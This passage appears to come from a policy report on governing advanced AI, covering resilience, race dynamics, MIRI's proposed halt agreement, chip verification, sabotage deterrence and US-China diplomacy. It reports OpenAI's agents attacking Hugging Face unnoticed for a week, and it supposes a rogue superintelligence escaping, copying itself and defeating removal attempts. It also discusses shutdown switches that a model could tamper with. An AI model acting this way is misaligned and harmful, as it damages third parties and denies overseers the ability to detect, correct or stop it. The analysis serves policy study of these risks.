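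Narayanan also limited the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture, saying that it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break. In a September post, he wrote that people can stay in control as long as AI research needs them at enough points, and that fully closed-loop self-improvement could end this. He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power. His position is close to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, though he still expects outside bottlenecks to keep self-improvement from leading automatically to superintelligence.

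### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Keeping dangerous abilities scarce would then require ever stricter controls on publishing models, and one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat them all. But Miotti thinks the supply of advanced chips is a bottleneck. Both claims may hold for different stages, because scarce chips can limit who trains the strongest model first but do much less to stop others from running a published one.

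Resilience would instead spread the defences across society. Narayanan and Kapoor want hospitals, schools and power grids to get help finding their software flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures also help against human attackers. But restricting a few companies is politically easier, because resilience needs money from the legislature and cooperation between many agencies, and the two admit that the US government is not known for either.

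Some proposals meant to build resilience could backfire. *AI as Normal Technology* favours competition and openly published models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but acknowledges that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, though nobody can recall a model once it is published. Screening DNA orders doesn't carry this danger, so it is a much safer choice for anyone unsure which view of AI is right.

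One critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs is deeply wrong, but agrees that the policy conclusions may be right. On this view, strong defences matter more because AI is not a normal technology.

### How much time defenders have

After a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have some time to prepare before an open model matches it and anyone can use that ability without the developer's safeguards. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had been about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That figure comes from general benchmarks, so the lag for a particular ability such as hacking could be longer or shorter.

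Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw that exists in a million computer systems, and an open model can do so three months later. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 125,000 are still vulnerable when the open model appears. A 12-month lag would leave only about 240. Hospitals and small public agencies may take three months to fix half of theirs. At that rate, a three-month lag would leave 500,000 of a million systems vulnerable, or 250,000 if trusted defenders also had access three months before the closed model's release. Restriction can therefore allow time to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that checks before release could give defenders a head start.

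Past experience in cybersecurity is fairly encouraging. For years, defenders have strengthened their systems using freely available programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers still caused billions of dollars of damage over that time.

The autumn of 2026 was less encouraging. In October someone leaked a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was ready, according to thezvi's *AI #191*. *Will AI Break the Internet?*, a post by a critic of the industry, reports that apparent amateurs used AI to hack more than 100 companies, sometimes for as little as $50 each. It also argues that hurried repairs have made outages more likely. The companies and officials involved in several large outages in November said they had no evidence of an attack. These accounts don't establish how much AI contributed, but they suggest that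 defenders can fail either by repairing software too slowly or by repairing it too quickly to test it.

Biological defences offer more chances to stop an attacker, who needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. If an outbreak still occurs and cases double every week, detecting it four weeks sooner means facing a sixteenth as many cases. But much of the preparation takes far longer than three months. Even in the Covid-19 pandemic, about 11 months passed between scientists publishing the virus's genome and Britain authorising the first fully tested vaccine. Governments therefore have to build laboratories, factories and stockpiles before they know which threat will come. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that work on institutions for governing advanced AI has to start before the dangerous capabilities exist, because the institutions would take years to build.

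### When there is no recovery

Resilience depends on enough people and institutions surviving, and remaining in charge, to repair the damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recoverable disaster with a loss of 100 and a 1% chance of an irreversible one with a loss of 10,000. The expected losses are 10 and 100, or 110 in total. Defences that prevent 80% of the recoverable damage and none of the irreversible damage reduce the total to 102. If the chance of the irreversible disaster is only 0.001%, the same defences reduce the total from 10.1 to 2.1. Resilience is worthwhile in both cases, but only someone who already thinks an irreversible loss is extremely unlikely can treat it as a replacement for restrictions on building superintelligence.

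Many of the same defences help before control is lost. A rogue agent, like a human hacker, has more trouble seizing computers whose owners have fixed their security flaws, and it can do less if nobody has given it access to bank accounts or factories. But if a superintelligence had already escaped, copied itself and learned to defeat every attempt to remove it, people would have no means of recovering. The same would be true if a ruler had used AI to seize permanent power. Independent courts and a free press may prevent that, but people could not rely on them afterwards.

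Incident reporting lets other developers fix a weakness before it causes something worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want mandatory reports of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers. Reports of near misses would be especially useful because they arrive while the damage is small. Liability can discourage companies from reporting, since their reports might be used as evidence against them. Aviation law partly addresses this by barring official investigators' accident reports from lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue using other evidence.

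A company must also notice an incident quickly, because a plan to shut down a dangerous system within minutes helps little if recognising the danger takes a week. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

An emergency shutdown plan needs automatic triggers, such as an agent reaching an outside network it has no permission to use. Stock exchanges do something similar with circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading when prices fall too far. If the automatic pause is short, a false alarm does fairly little harm, but hospitals and other essential users of the model would need a backup. The plan must also name who may order a longer shutdown, and staff should rehearse the plan. The shutdown switch must not depend on software the model can change, and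 the plan must cover every place where the model runs. A shutdown cannot reach stolen copies or copies the developer has published.

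## Could rival companies and states slow down or stop together?

A developer's shutdown plan covers only its own models. If one company or country stops while its rivals continue, it may only change who builds superintelligence first. Rivals can therefore end up racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace, unless they can agree to slow down and check that the others do so.

### Why careful teams cut corners

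*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build AI as a trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI), drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

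A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two companies with e = 1 have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each knows the other's. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still score 0.6, which the follower can match only by taking no precautions. If the leader were any safer, the follower would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, the follower has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

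The sums change if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

s = µ/(e × n)

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

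| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know each other's skill levels, because a leader that knows its lead is small can't take many precautions without losing it. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. When µ is 4 instead of 1, the risk for two hostile teams that know each other's skill levels falls from 67% to 23%, because skipping precautions gains a team relatively little.

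The result about knowledge does not rule out agreements that rely on inspection, because the teams in the model learn only how close their rivals are and cannot make a deal. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped gives nobody a reason to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, even finds that complete openness would end the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

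### One company's restraint against a common rule

Gan compares racing with coordination among three laboratories. They start with AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and aim for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. By the paper's formula, the laboratories would have to reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from half to about 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the estimated benefit of the rule depends on them.

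If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway, and the risk falls much less. Making every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting the pace, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Gan expects the White House Accord to leave the race as fast as before because it deals with audits and controls.

The model also separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants the prize for arriving first. The prize accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and coordinating, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. So even a laboratory that took full account of the danger to the others would have a strong reason to hurry.

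*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's conduct both mattered to how safely the player developed AI. However, the races were short, unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and the researchers had not registered these analyses in advance.

Governments may reason the same way the teams do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

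### Can companies compete on safety?

Companies describe a position much like the one in these models. OpenAI complained that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic no longer pledges to pause if rivals are close behind. Google has kept releasing AI models. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

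Amodei replies that companies also compete to be responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This is easy to add to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose that full safety would also bring a team recruits and customers worth 0.2, whether or not it wins the race, and that partial safety would bring a proportionate share. For two hostile teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the best level of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the risk falls from 50% to 30%. A benefit of 0.5 would reduce the risk to zero.

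But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published policy or an outside evaluator. They won't notice a test that a company quietly skipped. Rivals can also copy these visible practices without losing much time, whereas matching a long delay would set them back. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and he considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate.

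Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express quotes him as warning that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Employees have also called for a slowdown, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

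### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most detailed plan for stopping. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. The coalition would try to bring in every other country, because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

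The agreement limits training by the total number of computing operations a run uses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times what the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

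Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei, by contrast, prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Those thresholds fit the danger better than limits on chips, but inspectors can count chips before a model exists.

A limit on computing power would not stay effective by itself, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. They therefore also want to ban research that advances general AI or would defeat the agreement's checks. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they want to keep the ban narrow. It could still end up covering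 much of AI research, since the same discovery might improve both a medical model and a general one.

### Checking that nobody cheats

The plan would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. But someone who secretly linked 100 such clusters could reach the upper threshold in two weeks. The plan therefore depends on finding nearly all existing chips and tracking new ones.

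| Task | Method | Can states do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Records from the few companies that make them | Largely, if those companies' governments cooperate |
| Find existing chips | Sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | Partly; the methods exist, but nobody knows how many chips they would miss |
| Check what known chips are doing | Inspectors with continuous physical access | In principle, though it would be intrusive and could expose secrets |
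| Check chips from a distance | Tamper-resistant devices on the chip, or software reports of its activity | No; this is still research |
| Detect forbidden research | Interviews, intelligence, whistleblowers | Only unreliably, since an idea can fit in a notebook |

Remote checks would make the agreement much less intrusive, but they can't replace the search for chips, because the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the software. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about researchers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research.

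The longer a violator needs, the more time inspectors have to find the project. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance each year of finding a secret project. They would find about 78% of projects that take three years and 23% of those that take six months. The agreement leaves existing chips in use, which preserves today's AI services but lets a government that breaks the agreement start quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries instead dismantled the chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more.

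If a country breaks the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways, depending on how serious the danger was. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. The draft provides no remedy for a violator that can withstand sanctions and that nobody dares to attack, and the two leading members are the most likely to be in that position.

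Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures that let rivals gain some confidence in each other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States may not need an agreement to slow down or stop if each can wreck the others' AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other states.

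A threatened state could covertly sabotage a rival's training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres and finally to physical strikes. Knowing this, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, since sabotage is fairly easy. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. They would combine deterrence with controls that keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with efforts to strengthen each country's economy and military.

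Rivals have to detect a project before they can stop it. Satellites can easily spot a huge new data centre, but not a discovery that makes training much cheaper. From the outside, a data centre where AI is designing its own successor may look just like one that serves customers. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a change inside a laboratory. Transparency would help, but it requires some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

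A more basic weakness is that sabotage is a light punishment. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, while a wrecked training run mostly returns a state to where it started. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 100 and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked the project. Trying is then worthwhile unless rivals would stop it more than about 83% of the time. To stop it, rivals must both detect the project and sabotage it. If the two steps are equally likely to succeed, each would have to work more than about 91% of the time. Rivals could improve their odds by attacking repeatedly.

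If sabotage might instead lead to a war in which the government would lose 500, a 17% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. The threat therefore deters best when it could start a war, and that risk is also the main objection to it. A government whose data centres are failing may not know whether the attack will end there. Placing data centres away from people would limit deaths, and agreeing on the steps of escalation would limit misunderstandings, but a state that expects to be attacked may still strike first.

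It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Each new AI model is only somewhat better than the last, so no single advance is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. If ten large projects each have a 5% chance a year of looking dangerous when they are not, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is about 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the strategy's "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success and whose solutions can create new problems. States could negotiate a definite line, such as a limit on training or a ban on AI that builds its successor unaided, but they would then need ways to check compliance, much like those in MIRI's draft.

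The two plans are therefore more alike than they look, since MIRI's agreement also ultimately relies on the threat of disruption. The agreement's advantage is that states would settle in advance what counts as a breach and have more ways to resolve a suspicion before anyone attacks. Deterrence doesn't require states to sign anything, so they may fall back on it if talks fail.

### What could go wrong with a halt

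A worldwide halt would give somebody the power to track chips, monitor data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but they consider the present course worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, control might rest with one to ten people. They suggest safeguards including narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by more than one country. Shared control would be a weak safeguard at first, because two governments would make the decisions and both would gain from keeping everyone else behind.

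Whether a halt to AI development would concentrate more power than superintelligence itself depends on how near superintelligence is. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the halt would have created the only dangerous concentration of power. If superintelligence is a few years away, the powers needed to stop it may be smaller than the power it would give its owners.

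A halt could also lead some developers to continue in secret. The companies that obeyed would be the more careful ones, and a secret state project would have no outside evaluators, no published incidents and few staff free to complain. Scher and colleagues write that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false rumour of a secret project could force them to make the same choice.

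The halt might also never end. Possible conditions for lifting it include an established consensus that alignment methods work and years of success in alignment research. Scher and colleagues expect that this could take decades. If lifting the halt required both leading governments to agree, either could prolong it for fear of losing the race that followed. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would avoid this, but it would give them all a reason to prepare for a race as the expiry date approached.

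Such a race could be very fast, because chips would accumulate during the halt. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research. If laboratories halted for two years at the start of a race that would otherwise take 18 months, they would finish it about six and a half months after resuming. The total would be 30.5 months, so the 24-month halt would delay the end by only 12.5 months.

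On the model's assumptions, the halt still helps if safety research continues. By the last and most dangerous stage, laboratories would have done about one more year of safety research than without a halt, which cuts the danger at that stage to roughly a third. Governments could keep more of this benefit by also limiting chip production, or by raising the training limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. MIRI's draft provides for tracking new chips but lets companies keep making them.

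### Where diplomacy stands

Governments' agreements so far mostly concern exchanging information. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The agreement therefore doesn't commit either side to discussing AI that surpasses people.

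According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the dialogue had begun by 11 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the incident channel was still being prepared. Once it works, each country could promptly warn the other about a serious incident, which could prevent either from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, one of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage. The channel would also fit the first stage of MIRI's plan, but neither country has agreed to limit what it builds.

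Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An unwritten understanding is hard to enforce, and this one concerns the use of weapons rather than the building of superintelligence. VOA also reports that Wang, in a new essay, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

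The division at the United Nations in September was between the two leading AI powers and a group of smaller ones. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. China and the United States did not endorse the smaller countries' call for binding safety measures, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

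Countries without frontier laboratories still have some influence. Aguirre wants every government to exclude companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A large enough group of countries could make it expensive for a developer to fail those requirements, even if the United States and China didn't consent. Market exclusion would have less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research.

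Britain is trying to bring the two groups together. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* says the compact aims to ensure that people can notice problems in AI systems and intervene, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts assess how companies manage the risks, and that the public benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

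The institute also wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). That warning is stronger than the proposal it accompanied. The compact would set agreed limits on acceptable risk. It is not binding and does not aim to stop development, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

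Even this will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says few people know what form the compact will take and it will need American and Chinese approval. Britain will probably start private talks rather than make any major move in Miami. One person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that some countries might go ahead without the rest. Common standards among them could make later inspections easier, but would not by themselves slow the leading developers.

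The leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. If the tasks that frontier models can complete keep doubling in length every four months, they will be about eight times as long by then.
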